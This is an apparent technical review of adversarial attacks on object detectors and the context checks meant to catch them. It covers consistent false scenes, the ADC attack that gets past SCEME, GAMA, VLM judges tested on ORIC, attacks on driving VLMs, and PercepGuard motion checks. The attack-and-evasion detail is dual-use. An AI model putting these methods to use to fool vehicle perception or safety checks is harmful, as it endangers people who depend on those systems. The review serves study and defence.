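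## How do attacks that respect the context get through?

An attacker can pass a context check by changing several objects together, so that the false labels describe an ordinary scene. If the check is a neural network, the attacker can also alter the image so that the network overestimates how well the labels fit. In the Riverside group's digital experiments, both methods succeeded in most attempts when the attacker had full access to the detector.

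### A false scene that holds together

A context check only requires labels to fit the rest of the scene, so it can miss false labels that fit together. In the street scene from the start, changing the crosswalk's label to "boat" raises an alarm because a boat is unlikely near a stop sign. Cai and colleagues avoid the alarm by also changing the stop sign's label to "water". The detector then reports a person, a boat and water, which is an ordinary scene at a lake, so the check passes it.

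The check still makes the attacker's task harder, because more changes have to succeed. If each change succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, two would both succeed 81% of the time and five would all succeed 59% of the time. The check also rules out some goals. An attacker who needs the detector to report both the boat and the stop sign can't pass the check if the graph has no edge between them.

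An attacker who can change every object can always find labels that pass the context check. The simplest way is to give every object the same false label, which leaves no pairs of classes to test. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the attacker tried to make the detector label a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person as boats. The detector labeled the dog and the sofa as boats and missed the cat and the person. The attack counted as a success because its goal was to relabel the dog, and the two missed objects could not conflict with the other labels.

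Most scenes allow many other plans. If ten classes have an edge to the chosen false label and the scene has four other objects, there are 10,000 ways to relabel those objects with classes that fit that label. Some of these plans would fail because the supporting labels clash with each other. Cai and colleagues' planning procedure requires each supporting label to have an edge to the chosen label, but does not compare the supporting labels with one another. In the earlier five-image example, boat and stop sign each have an edge to person but none to each other, so a plan that reported all three would follow the procedure and still trigger the alarm. Cai and colleagues' results may therefore slightly understate what consistent plans can achieve.

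### Helper objects

Members of the same group also used context to make attacks on ordinary detectors more reliable. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) reasoned that detectors also rely on context, so a false label should be easier to produce when the surroundings support it. They call the object to be mislabeled the "victim" and the objects that support its new label "helpers". A helper can be a real object with a changed label or an object that isn't there.

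They chose helpers using three sets of statistics from training images: how often two classes appear together, how far apart they usually are, and how tall and wide one class usually is when the other is present. In one example, the attacker wants the detector to report a bird as a table. Chairs make up 46% of the pairings with tables, so the plan also makes the detector report a second bird as a chair. If that isn't enough, it adds a false chair of typical size at a typical distance from the table.

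The attacker prepares the perturbation on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then submits the image to an unknown detector. If the detector doesn't report the chosen label, the attacker adds another helper and tries again. This takes two to six queries, whereas attacks based on queries alone often need hundreds or thousands.

Cai, Xie and colleagues tested 500 images from each collection. For each victim, they chose a random target label that was not already in the image. The table shows how often, on average, six unknown detectors gave the victim that label when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 30 steps.

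| Attack | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 34.5% | 21.8% |
| Victim and random helpers | 45.8% | 31.4% |
| Victim and helpers that fit the context | 51.0% | 34.9% |

About 70% of the improvement came from adding helpers of any kind. Choosing helpers that fit the context added only 5.1 points on VOC and 3.5 on COCO. Some of the gain from random helpers probably came from having several attempts, since the attack on the victim alone had only one. For one detector on COCO, random helpers did slightly better than those chosen to fit the context (47.8% against 46.2%).

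None of these detectors ran a context check, so the experiment shows that a supportive scene makes a detector somewhat easier to fool, but not that the resulting scene would pass one.

Cai, Xie and colleagues also found evidence that an attacker may not need the defender's own co-occurrence counts. For the 20 classes that VOC and COCO share, matching rows of the two datasets' co-occurrence tables had an average correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people account for a large share of the pairings in most rows of both tables, which by itself would produce a high correlation. The graph test depends on which rare pairs have no edge, and two tables can differ on those while matching closely on the common pairs.

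### A plan for a single attempt

In the zero-query attack, the attacker can't see the detector's output and has to plan every change in advance. Cai and colleagues added a context check to the victim's system for this attack. The check was the same co-occurrence graph that the attacker used for planning.

Many plans satisfy the graph, so the attacker needs a way to choose between them. Cai and colleagues measured how often a perturbation could turn each class into each other class on a detector the attacker controls. For every object, they then chose the supporting label most likely to work. For example, if both "water" and "person" fit beside a boat, and a stop sign can be turned into water 70% of the time but into a person only 40% of the time, the plan would use water.

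These measurements take a lot of computation. VOC's 20 classes allow 380 changes from one class to another, and COCO's 80 allow 6,320. The attacker has to repeat the measurements for each substitute detector and each perturbation size.

The table gives the fooling rates for the largest perturbation, 50 steps per pixel value. An attack counts as successful here only if the victim receives the chosen label and the whole list of detections passes the graph test. The attacker prepared every perturbation on Faster R-CNN, the known detector, and each range covers three detectors unknown to the attacker.

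| Attack | VOC, known detector | VOC, unknown detectors | COCO, known detector | COCO, unknown detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for the other objects | 34.0% | 25–30% | 55.2% | 24–35% |
| Victim only | 60.0% | 30–35% | 71.4% | 24–38% |
| Consistent plan, chosen at random | 90.0% | 47–54% | 82.2% | 30–44% |
| Consistent plan, chosen as most likely to work | 92.6% | 51–62% | 85.0% | 34–48% |
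| Consistent changes added one at a time, with up to five rounds of feedback | 95.0% | 62–75% | 89.2% | 45–59% |

Consistency accounts for most of the planned attack's success. On VOC, choosing the plan most likely to work added 2.6 points on the known detector and 3 to 9 points on the unknown ones. The resource-intensive measurements used for this choice are therefore useful but not essential.

The attack succeeds much less often when the attacker does not know the detector. With changes of up to 10 steps, it succeeded 70.6% of the time on the known detector but only 23% to 28% of the time on the others. Success also depends on which detector the attacker uses as a substitute. When the attacker prepared the largest perturbations on Libra R-CNN, the success rate on unknown detectors fell to between 34% and 51%.

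Attacks often failed for reasons unrelated to context. In one example, the attacker wanted the detector to report a horse as a cat, but it reported a sheep. In others, the detector treated the target object as background, which happened more often with small perturbations. An operator who sees few successful attacks of this kind should not assume that the context check stopped the rest.

### How much does a single change achieve?

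The comparison between random labels and the planned attack makes the check look more useful than it is. Assigning random labels to every object gives the check many chances to find a missing edge in the graph, but an attacker who wants one false label doesn't need to do that. Changing only the victim object is easier, and this already succeeded in 60.0% of cases on VOC and 71.4% on COCO.

Cai and colleagues list this attack as "Few-Query 0", the starting point of the attack with feedback. It can change more than one object, because they also gave the victim's new label to any object that overlapped it substantially. Otherwise it doesn't use context.

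Of every 100 such attempts on VOC, 60 produced the chosen label and passed. The graph flagged at most the other 40, and fewer if some of those failed to produce the label. It therefore caught at most 40% of the attacks that produced the chosen label on VOC, and at most 29% on COCO. It missed attacks on VOC partly because people appear with every other class in that dataset.

What this result shows about ordinary attacks depends on how Cai and colleagues chose the victim's new label. In the attack with helpers, they drew it at random from the classes absent from the image. The zero-query paper doesn't state how they chose it or what threshold they used for an edge. If they drew it at random again, the graph misses most single-label attacks even when the attacker ignores context. If they favoured labels that suited the scene, the result is closer to a test of an attacker who pays a little attention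 to context, and the graph might catch random labels more often.

Under either reading, planning mattered less than the headline comparison with random labels suggests. Against the known detector on VOC, the planned attack's fooling rate was 59 points higher than with random labels, but 33 points higher than with changing the victim alone. On COCO, the gain over changing the victim alone was 14 points. Against unknown detectors, that gain was 21 to 32 points on VOC and 7 to 14 on COCO.

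### Deceiving a learned check

SCEME should be harder to fool than a graph because it uses features of every region, not just a list of labels. But those features come from the image, so an attacker can alter them by changing pixels. Yin and colleagues exploited this in ADC, an adaptive attack that searches for one perturbation that fools Faster R-CNN while keeping SCEME's alarm scores low.

They could not search for both effects directly. SCEME picks an auto-encoder according to the label that Faster R-CNN predicts, so changing the label also changes the test. In addition, the auto-encoders are separate from the detector, which prevents the attacker from tracing an alarm score back to individual pixels in one calculation. ADC therefore approximates the search in three stages:

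1. It finds a perturbation that produces the false label.
2. It works out how the context profiles would have to change for the auto-encoders to reconstruct them well.
3. It adjusts the perturbation so that the image produces those profiles and keeps the false label.

In the simplified stop sign example from earlier, the profile of 0.8 and 0.9 scored 0.245 because the second number, the influence of the crosswalk, was too high for a speed limit sign. In the second stage, the attacker would find that a profile of 0.8 and 0.3 scores only 0.005. In the third, the attacker would change the image until the region produced roughly that profile. The crosswalk would still be in the picture but would no longer have much influence on the description that SCEME tests.

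Yin and colleagues chose the false labels at random and set SCEME's threshold so that it flagged 10% of clean images. For misclassification attacks, the bypass rate rose from 19.9% to 90.5% on VOC and from 11.9% to 83.7% on COCO. Since the bypass rate only covers attacks that fooled the detector, the table shows it multiplied by the fooling rate, which gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and bypassed the check. The first column of results shows how often an ordinary attack fooled the detector, which is its success rate without a context check.

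| Attack | Ordinary attack, no check | Ordinary attack, with SCEME | ADC, full knowledge | ADC, design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, VOC | 97% | 19% | 80% | 81% |
| Hiding, VOC | 99% | 30% | 86% | 74% |
| Appearing, VOC | 91% | 39% | 66% | 66% |
| Misclassification, COCO | 93% | 11% | 73% | 64% |
| Hiding, COCO | 97% | 11% | 69% | 69% |
| Appearing, COCO | 78% | 15% | 57% | 52% |

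The last column covers grey-box attacks. The attacker knew how the detector and SCEME worked but didn't have their parameters or training images. The attacker therefore trained copies of both on other images from the same collection. For misclassification on VOC, the bypass rate was 92.3%, slightly higher than with full knowledge. Keeping the parameters secret gave SCEME almost no protection, although it made the detector harder to fool in some cases. The attacker still had the right architecture and classes and similar photographs, so the result doesn't show how well the attacks would work if the attacker had to guess the design.

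At the threshold Yin and colleagues used, SCEME's alarms gave almost no information about whether a VOC image had been attacked with ADC. SCEME flagged 9.5% of the misclassification attacks that fooled the detector, against 10% of clean images. It flagged only 3.6% of the appearing attacks, so an alarm was slight evidence against an appearing attack. Changing the threshold would probably not help much, because images with misclassification attacks had nearly the same distribution of scores as clean images, both overall and within each class. SCEME did a little better on COCO, where it flagged 14% to 24% of the attacks that fooled the detector.

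SCEME still gave some protection, because the attacker had to use part of a limited perturbation to satisfy the check, which left less for fooling the detector. Comparing ADC with an ordinary attack on an unprotected detector gives a fairer measure of that protection. The success rate of an attacker with full knowledge fell by 13 to 29 points, depending on the type of attack and the dataset, much less than the 51 to 86 points for attackers who ignored the check. The check also raised a false alarm on one clean image in ten.

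### Does the false scene have to make sense?

The argument for context checks is that they force an attacker to construct a plausible scene. The co-occurrence graph does force this, because labels are the only input an attacker can manipulate, but it is less clear that SCEME does.

Some of ADC's results seem to make the scene more consistent. When Yin and colleagues made the detector label a car as a TV monitor, it also reported part of the parking lot as a table. When they made it label another car as a bicycle, it also reported a nonexistent person on top. They had not specified either extra detection; both resulted from the search for a lower alarm score.

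But ADC also worked when the attacker could only alter the pixels inside the victim's box. The table shows the results on VOC.

| Attack | Fooling rate, whole image | Fooling rate, victim's box | Bypass rate, whole image | Bypass rate, victim's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 88.6% | 66.7% | 90.5% | 88.7% |
| Hiding | 98.6% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Appearing | 68.2% | 34.5% | 96.4% | 95.2% |

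The restriction made the detector harder to fool but hardly changed the share of successful attacks that passed SCEME. In the misclassification attacks, the false label was random and most of the surroundings were untouched, so many of the resulting scenes should have been odd. Yet 88.7% of them passed, which suggests that the attacker was mainly changing how SCEME described the victim rather than making the scene more plausible.

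There are other possible explanations. The bypass rate leaves out attempts that failed to fool the detector, and the successful ones may have been those where the random label happened to suit the scene. Changes inside the box can also affect nearby detections. Yin and colleagues interpret the lower fooling rates as a sign that the attacker needs to alter the surroundings to achieve consistency, which may be part of the reason. To settle the question, someone would have to show the final label lists to people or run them through a separate co-occurrence test.

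An attacker can't change how a graph reads the labels it receives, but the graph accepts many false scenes. SCEME uses much more evidence, which an attacker can tamper with. SCENE-BERT may be a compromise, since it judges whole scenes but receives only labels and rough positions, but neither the zero-query experiments nor those with ADC included it. An attacker would have to find false labels that SCENE-BERT rates as likely. It failed to flag a bus changed to a car, which suggests that such labels exist for many scenes.

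On COCO, the share of ADC attempts that both fooled the detector and passed SCEME tended to fall as the number of objects in the image rose. Yin and colleagues suspect that it is harder to change a victim and keep it consistent with many other objects, which would support the idea behind context checks. But they report only the combined rate, so the detector may simply have been harder to fool in crowded images. SCEME also flags an image if any region exceeds the threshold, so it has more chances to flag an image with more regions.

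### What the tests leave out

All of the experiments by Cai, Yin and their colleagues changed the pixels of digital images. To perturb a whole image, an attacker has to control it somewhere between the camera and the detector, and an attacker who can do that may have simpler options. Someone with a sticker can usually alter only one object. The tests that changed only the victim's box are closer to that case. In those tests, about 59% of misclassification attempts on each collection both fooled the detector and passed SCEME, as did 33% of appearing attacks on VOC and 39% on COCO. The tests still gave the attacker exact control over every pixel in the box, which a printed sticker does not.

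Attackers may also be able to alter an object's surroundings in the real world. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) describes placing patterns around objects that a detector views from above, without covering the objects. The attack was stronger when the pattern was larger and closer to its target. It was designed to defeat the detector. A pattern that also had to pass a context check would have to do both under changing light and viewing angles.

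Another kind of attack alters one object to disrupt the detection of another. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) does this with objects that don't overlap, and covers five detectors and all 80 COCO classes. The aim is to hide the attacker's intent, not to make the labels fit together. However, this makes it harder to investigate an incident with a context check, because the altered object and the wrongly detected one may be in different parts of the image.

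The attackers in the main experiments also knew a lot about the defender's context. In the zero-query tests, they used the same label list and co-occurrence graph as the defender. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare in practice, and suggest testing attackers whose data, labels or notion of context differ from the defender's. A detector that also recognised trailers, crosswalks and lamp posts could report a label that an attacker working with COCO's 80 classes had not planned for. The extra label might clash with the false scene, but it might just as easily fit. The size of this effect is unknown, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to protect a system by keeping its class list private.

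### An attack that learns context from captions

In *GAMA*, a later paper from the same group, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) trained a network that produces a perturbation for any image in one step, without planning each attack separately. They trained it to fool multi-label classifiers, which list the objects in an image without drawing boxes around them. They then tested it on classifiers of this kind and on ones that give each image a single label.

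The training uses CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Aich and colleagues write short captions, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog", for pairs of classes that a co-occurrence table shows appearing together. For each training image, they take a random sample of the captions and pick the one whose CLIP vector is least similar to the image's. The network learns to move the image's features away from their original values and towards those of the caption. An image of a sofa and a bottle might be pushed towards "car and bicycle", which is wrong but describes an ordinary scene.

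This does not guarantee a consistent result, because the attack only has to make the classifier wrong and doesn't target a specific list of labels. To test consistency, Aich and colleagues perturbed all the test images, recorded which pairs of labels the classifier output, and calculated the share of these pairs that also appeared in the original co-occurrence table. Their "context score" is the harmonic mean of this share and the misclassification rate, so an attack with a share of 90% and a misclassification rate of 60% would score 72%.

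GAMA had the highest context score of the attacks they compared, on both VOC and COCO, and they describe it as the best at going undetected. The score is weak evidence for that claim because it pools the label pairs from the whole test set, whereas a context check judges one image at a time. Suppose 100 attacked images produce 50 different label pairs, and only one is missing from the table. Then 98% of the pairs are in the table, but if the missing pair occurs in 40 of the images, the check would flag all 40. A high misclassification rate can also raise the score without making the labels any more consistent.

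Aich and colleagues also tested the attack on four object detectors, including two that use transformers. When trained against one of their classifiers on VOC, the network reduced the detectors' mean average precision on COCO from 0.594 to 0.121. GAMA is therefore good evidence that a perturbation learned from multi-object scenes transfers between models. It is limited evidence about how often the result would pass a context check, because they did not combine these detectors with one.

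### How have defenders replied?

The published responses to these attacks are mostly proposals. Cai and colleagues suggest that defenders constantly update their training data and label sets, and build more sophisticated models of context. Yin and colleagues also call for better context models, possibly designed with attackers in mind. Neither paper tests a defence of this kind.

Updating the data could weaken the check, as with the boats on trailers, because each new edge also lets more false scenes pass. Changing the label set is more promising because it makes the attacker's plan outdated, but it requires a detector trained on the new classes.

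A richer model of context would rule out more false scenes, but only if the attacker can't alter its inputs as easily as the detector's. For example, a crosswalk mislabeled as a boat is still flat, painted on the road and the wrong shape for a boat. A model that checked those properties might flag it even if the stop sign had been relabeled as water. SCEME already used the background and the layout, and ADC still got past it.

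Using several cameras can make these attacks harder. UC Riverside's *protecting computer vision adversarial attacks* (2022) suggests defences that consider how objects relate across the cameras' images. The attacker would then have to make the false scene consistent from every angle. A digital attacker with access to all the feeds might manage this, but someone altering a single feed would leave the true scene visible in the others.

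Withholding the detector's output from outsiders is a simpler defense with some support in existing results, because it removes the feedback that helps an attacker improve a failed attempt. Against VOC detectors unknown to the attacker, attacks succeeded 62% to 75% of the time with five rounds of feedback, compared with 51% to 62% for the best plan without feedback. The benefit is modest, and an operator can't always hide how a system reacts. For example, if a vehicle brakes for a false pedestrian, the attacker can tell what it detected.

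The other measure is to process the image before detection. Cai and colleagues applied light JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and concluded that their attack was resilient to it. This is fair for the largest perturbations, where success on the known detector fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. For the smallest, success fell from 70.6% to 55.8% on the known detector and from an average of 26% to 17% on unknown detectors. The attacker had not prepared for compression, so one who did would probably recover some of that loss.

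## Can vision-language models judge what fits a scene?

Vision-language models can judge whether an object suits a scene, but their learned associations also affect which objects they report. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both an image and text as input. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, score how well an image matches a caption. Others, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, answer questions about an image in words. Both kinds learn which things go together from huge collections of images and text, without anyone counting how often pairs of objects co-occur.

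According to *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua et al., 2026), most vision systems before about 2019 got their commonsense knowledge from databases of facts that people had compiled. Since 2022, large models have mostly stored this knowledge in their own parameters, which makes it harder to inspect and control. An operator can look up why a co-occurrence graph rejected a boat beside a stop sign, but a VLM has no comparable record to check.

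### Two ways to ask

The simpler method is to give the model only the list of detections and ask whether anything is out of place. A text-only language model could do this. Like SCENE-BERT, it would judge the list as a whole, but it would not be limited to 80 classes or to pairs that appear in one image collection. A co-occurrence table may have no data on a hair dryer beside a toaster, but the model could accept the pair because its training text describes homes that contain both. It could also give a reason, such as "boats are rarely on roads unless they are on a trailer", which an operator could check against the image.

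A language model given only a list of detected objects lacks the same information about the image as a co-occurrence table does. If an attack relabels the objects in a street scene as things found at a lake, a model that knows more about lakes will only rate the list as more plausible.

The other method is to show the model the image and ask two questions about each detection: is the object there, and does it fit the scene? The invented examples below show why the questions need separate answers.

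| Detection | Is it there? | Does it fit? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real car on a motorway | Yes | Yes | Accept it |
| A real horse on a motorway | Yes | No | Accept it and slow down |
| A false boat beside a stop sign | No | No | Raise an alarm |
| A false pedestrian on a crossing | No | Yes | Raise an alarm |

A co-occurrence check can answer only the second question, so it treats the real horse like the false boat and misses the false pedestrian. A VLM that answered the first question reliably would get all four right. It could also use relations that a list leaves out. For example, Mahmud and colleagues describe a detector that reports a cup in mid-air, where a person would expect a table underneath. They call building this kind of physical knowledge into detectors an open research problem.

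Including the image makes the check much slower. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour et al., 2025) reports 851 milliseconds per image for LLaVA-7B and 80 for the newer NVILA, both on an A100, a data-centre processor. The paper gives the target for a vehicle's perception system as under 100 milliseconds. Storing LLaVA-7B's parameters at lower precision, which usually saves computation, increased the delay to 2.2 seconds at 8 bits and 11.7 seconds at 4 bits.

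If a system asked about 20 detections one at a time, even NVILA would need about 1.6 seconds. A single question about all of them should be faster. The system could also run the VLM only when a check that needs less compute raises an alarm, but then the VLM would never examine the attacks that the first check missed.

### When the scene outweighs the object

The two questions are useful only if the model answers each independently of the other. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested this with objects that are present but unexpected, and objects that are expected but absent. In one example, GPT-5 failed to recognise a prominent train in an office. In another, it reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

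Both errors can come from combining expectations about the scene with evidence from the pixels. Suppose the baseball field alone suggests an 80% chance of a ball, or odds of 4 to 1, while the pixels favour "no ball" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of a ball, so the model answers yes. Now suppose the office alone suggests a 1% chance of a train, while the pixels favour a train by 20 to 1. The combined probability is 17%, so the model answers no.

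Judging a label by whether it fits the scene is sensible for ordinary photographs, but it fails when an attacker has chosen a false label that fits.

In a pilot test, Li, Ling and colleagues changed the objects in 50 questions from the POPE benchmark but kept the images. For example, a question about a bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle that was also there. Four models scored 96 to 100 on the original questions but 58 to 61 on the new ones. The scores are F1, averaged over "yes" and "no" questions, and random guessing would get about 50. The sample was small and the researchers chose the new objects by hand, so the full benchmark gives a better estimate.

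ORIC-Bench has 2,000 questions about COCO images. To find unexpected objects, Li, Ling and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in each image and asked whether a smaller one would be present. They kept the objects that GPT-5 wrongly said would be absent. To find expected objects that were absent, they used CLIP to pick a similar image and rank the missing objects by how well they matched it. They checked 300 of the questions by hand and found errors in 2%.

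The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer. The last two models are open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for any object named in text.

| Model | Denied an unexpected object that was present | Reported an expected object that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
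| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| OWLv2 | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8.3% | 44.9% |

(For GPT-5, the paper's figure for absent objects implies an error rate of 11.4%, but its overall averages are consistent only with 13.4%.)

In a context check, the first kind of error would be a false alarm about a real object, such as the horse on the motorway, and the second would be a missed attack, such as the false pedestrian. GPT-5 rejected about 87% of the plausible false objects, most of which a check on labels would probably have accepted, and this is the best reason to consider a VLM for this job. But nobody had altered these images to make the absent objects seem present, so the result is weak evidence of how many attacks GPT-5 would catch.

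Context clearly contributed to the errors. When Li, Ling and colleagues asked about absent objects, GPT-5 wrongly reported 3.9% of those chosen at random and 15.6% of those chosen to suit the scene. For objects that were present, its error rate rose from 18.5% for random ones to 28.1% for unexpected ones. Some of this increase may be due to size, since the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of those in each image. Size can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 also recognised a smaller share of the large objects in ORIC-Bench than in POPE (84% against 94%). The test was harder for GPT-5 than for the other models, because GPT-5 itself had chosen which objects were unexpected.

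An 18.5% error rate on randomly chosen real objects would be a serious problem for a context check. If the check flagged every detection that GPT-5 classified as absent, and its errors were independent, it would flag 56% of clean images with four kinds of object. The actual rate would probably be lower because a detector would also miss many of the objects that GPT-5 missed. A check could also show the model each detection's box, whereas ORIC's questions were about the whole image. Cropping the image to the box should reduce the influence of the scene, but the model would then also need the full image to judge whether the object fits.

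The procedure for choosing unexpected objects is a list-only check, and every object it selected was a false alarm. Li, Ling and colleagues do not report how many real objects GPT-5 rejected in total. They asked whether GPT-5 would expect an object, not whether it would be out of place. In their example, GPT-5 did not expect an apple, a banana or an orange, although few people would find fruit suspicious in most rooms. A list-based check should therefore test whether an object would be out of place, or it will flag ordinary objects that are merely hard to guess.

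Li, Ling and colleagues also examined mistakes that three of the best models made regardless of how the question was worded. They attributed about half of these mistakes to the scene as a whole and 28% to 38% to objects that usually appear together. In the rest, one item was missing from a set, and the other items suggested it was there.

Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 600 similar questions, rewarding correct answers. Afterward, the model wrongly marked 10.2% of the expected but absent objects as present, down from 15.3%, and missed 24.1% of the unexpected objects that were present, down from 25.5%. In a context check, the trained model would catch more plausible false detections but hardly reduce false alarms about unusual real objects. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

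### Finding the same objects in two images

*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores on a harder task. Its Common-O Bench has more than 10,500 pairs of new images, 45% photographed and the rest computer-generated, each showing three to seven objects. The model must select, from a list of candidates, every object that appears in both images. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 35% of the pairs. On a separate set with 8 to 16 objects per image, no model got more than about 1% right.

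An answer counts only if the whole selection is correct, so these scores do not mean that the models misjudge 65% or 99% of objects. A model that judged each of seven candidates correctly 90% of the time would pass 48% of the pairs. The models did much better when Ross and colleagues asked whether one object was in one image, which is closer to what a context check needs. The two-image task is more relevant to a check that compares views from several cameras.

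The models also selected objects that the images did not have in common. Across the main benchmark, 53% of answers included at least one such object. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on which objects appeared together in training. They did not test this directly, but found that accuracy tended to fall as the similarity of the shared objects, measured with a language model, rose. However, similar objects do not always appear together, and a model may confuse them because they look alike. ORIC gives stronger evidence of a bias towards expected objects because it compares them with objects chosen at random.

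### Can an attacker fool the judge as well?

An attacker who alters the image also alters the VLM's input. This is more likely to defeat the check if a perturbation made for the detector also fools the VLM. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give some reason to think such perturbations often won't. They trained six VLMs to classify road signs, choose a steering direction, and find cars and draw boxes around them. They then used three existing attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road, and camouflage on cars.

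A standard YOLOv5 sign classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 56%, while NVILA's fell from 99% to 86%. For car detection, a YOLOv5 detector fell from 97% to 62%, while NVILA stayed above 99%. The abstract reports an average loss below 8% for the VLMs, but the published accuracies show a loss of nearly 9 points across all tasks for models trained on one task each, and about 13 points for signs.

Without the extra training, the VLMs classified at most 31% of the signs correctly and placed bounding boxes badly, so an off-the-shelf model would have been a poor checker. MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running a VLM alongside the vehicle's usual perception system, but they report each model's accuracy separately, not how many attacks comparing their outputs would reveal. The attacks were designed for conventional models, so the experiments do not measure resistance to an attacker who targets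 the VLM.

VLMs are vulnerable to attacks designed for them, even when the attacker has no access to the model. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, used a substitute model to alter driving videos, then tested the altered videos on three VLMs that describe traffic scenes. On one dataset, the attack succeeded in 84.2% of cases against Qwen2.5-VL and in 46.2% against Dolphins, a model built for driving. However, they defined success by how much the wording of the description changed. Two descriptions of the same scene can share few words, such as "a car waits at the light" and "a vehicle has stopped at the signal", so these rates don't show how often a VLM would confirm a false object.

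Two earlier attacks that Bin Jahlan and colleagues review are more directly relevant. ADVEDM makes a VLM perceive one extra object in a scene or miss one that is there, while preserving the rest, which leads to plausible but wrong actions. This is close to a context-consistent attack on a VLM used as the checker. In the other attack, physical patches made for one driving VLM also worked on others, especially when the models shared an image encoder based on CLIP. A checker that shares an encoder with the system it checks may therefore make the same mistakes. VLMs also process written text in images, and some attacks exploit this by using misleading text in the traffic scene, which would not directly affect a table of counts.

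Other researchers use VLMs to detect altered images without asking whether the scene makes sense. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly an image matches 70 general prompts about things such as animals, vehicles and plants. They connect prompts with similar meanings in a graph, then check whether connected prompts get similar scores and whether the scores stay stable after a slight shift or blur of the image. A small network combines these measurements into an alarm score.

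The method had a ROC-AUC between 0.91 and nearly 1 against five standard attacks when trained on the same kind of attack. When the attacks were adapted to the method, its average ROC-AUC fell to 0.79 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. It still did better than four methods based on distances between image features, but the drop shows how much the standard tests overstate its protection. The task was image classification, and the attacks targeted CLIP, not a separate object detector. The full method took about 30 milliseconds per image on an A100, compared with 6 milliseconds for a check on the classifier's confidence.

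*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) protects VLMs that answer driving questions. The system looks for signs of tampering and greys out suspicious patches. For changes spread across the whole image, it adjusts the text prompt, but only if CLIP scores the image and original prompt as a poor match. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches but only 1.06% against changes to the whole image. A false object that suits the question might keep the CLIP score high, and the system would then leave the prompt unchanged.

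None of these papers tests a VLM as a context check on an object detector under context-consistent attack. ORIC tests the judgement closest to the one such a check would make, but it has no attacker, and the papers with attackers measure other tasks. It is therefore unclear how often a perturbation that makes a detector report water instead of a stop sign would also make a VLM confirm that the water is there.

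## Which other consistency checks cover what co-occurrence misses?

Checks on an object's size, motion, surface or parts can expose a false label that fits the rest of the scene. They don't need a second object, so they also work on a lone pedestrian. But most of them estimate these properties from the camera image, so an attacker who alters the image to change a label may be able to change the estimates too.

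### A person relabelled as a car

Suppose an attack makes a detector report a pedestrian on a city street as a car. A co-occurrence check would not flag the error, because a car is plausible in a scene with other cars and traffic lights.

A size check could catch some errors that co-occurrence misses, such as a person labelled as a car. The height of an object in an image is roughly its real height multiplied by the camera's focal length, in pixels, and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres fills a box 85 pixels high and 25 wide. At the same distance, the back of a car 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide would fill a box 75 pixels high and 90 wide. The person's box is therefore about the right height for a car but much too narrow. Even if the distance were unknown, a check could flag the box's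 proportions, because no ordinary car is three times as tall as it is wide.

A speed check can't catch an attack that makes the detector label a pedestrian as a car, because a car in a queue can move at walking pace, about 5 km/h. It would catch the opposite attack on a car moving at 60 km/h, because no one can run that fast.

| Check | Person relabelled as a car | Car relabelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
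| Co-occurrence | No alarm | No alarm |
| Size and proportions | Alarm, unless the attack also widens the box | Alarm, unless the attack also narrows the box |
| Speed | No alarm | Alarm in fast traffic, none in slow traffic |
| Position on a map | Alarm on a pavement, none on a road | Alarm on a motorway, none at a crossing |

Physical limits, such as the fact that a person on foot cannot move at 60 km/h, hold even in places that the training data do not cover. Most of the systems below lose some of this advantage because they learn which sizes and movements are typical. A map check that flags a car on a pavement makes the same kind of statistical judgement as a co-occurrence graph, because a car there is unusual but possible. None of the systems below directly tests support, one of Biederman's five relations, so a hydrant in mid-air might still pass.

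### Comparing an object's class with its motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as expected for its label. A tracker links the boxes around one object across several video frames. A recurrent network, which updates its memory with each new box, then predicts the object's class from the position, height and width of the boxes alone. If this prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

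The main experiments used patches on cars to make a YOLOv3 detector report a person. The videos came from BDD100K, a collection of real driving footage, and from the Carla driving simulator. In the Carla tests, PercepGuard also received the camera vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed. The table gives the results for the larger patches (60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image) and for attacks that could alter most of the scene.

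| Attack | Videos | Fooled the detector | PercepGuard flagged, of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | BDD100K | 92.9% | 100% |
| Patch, adaptive | BDD100K | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Most of the scene, adaptive | BDD100K | 88.1% | 42.4% |
| Patch, adaptive | Carla, with speeds | 88.8% | 99.4% |
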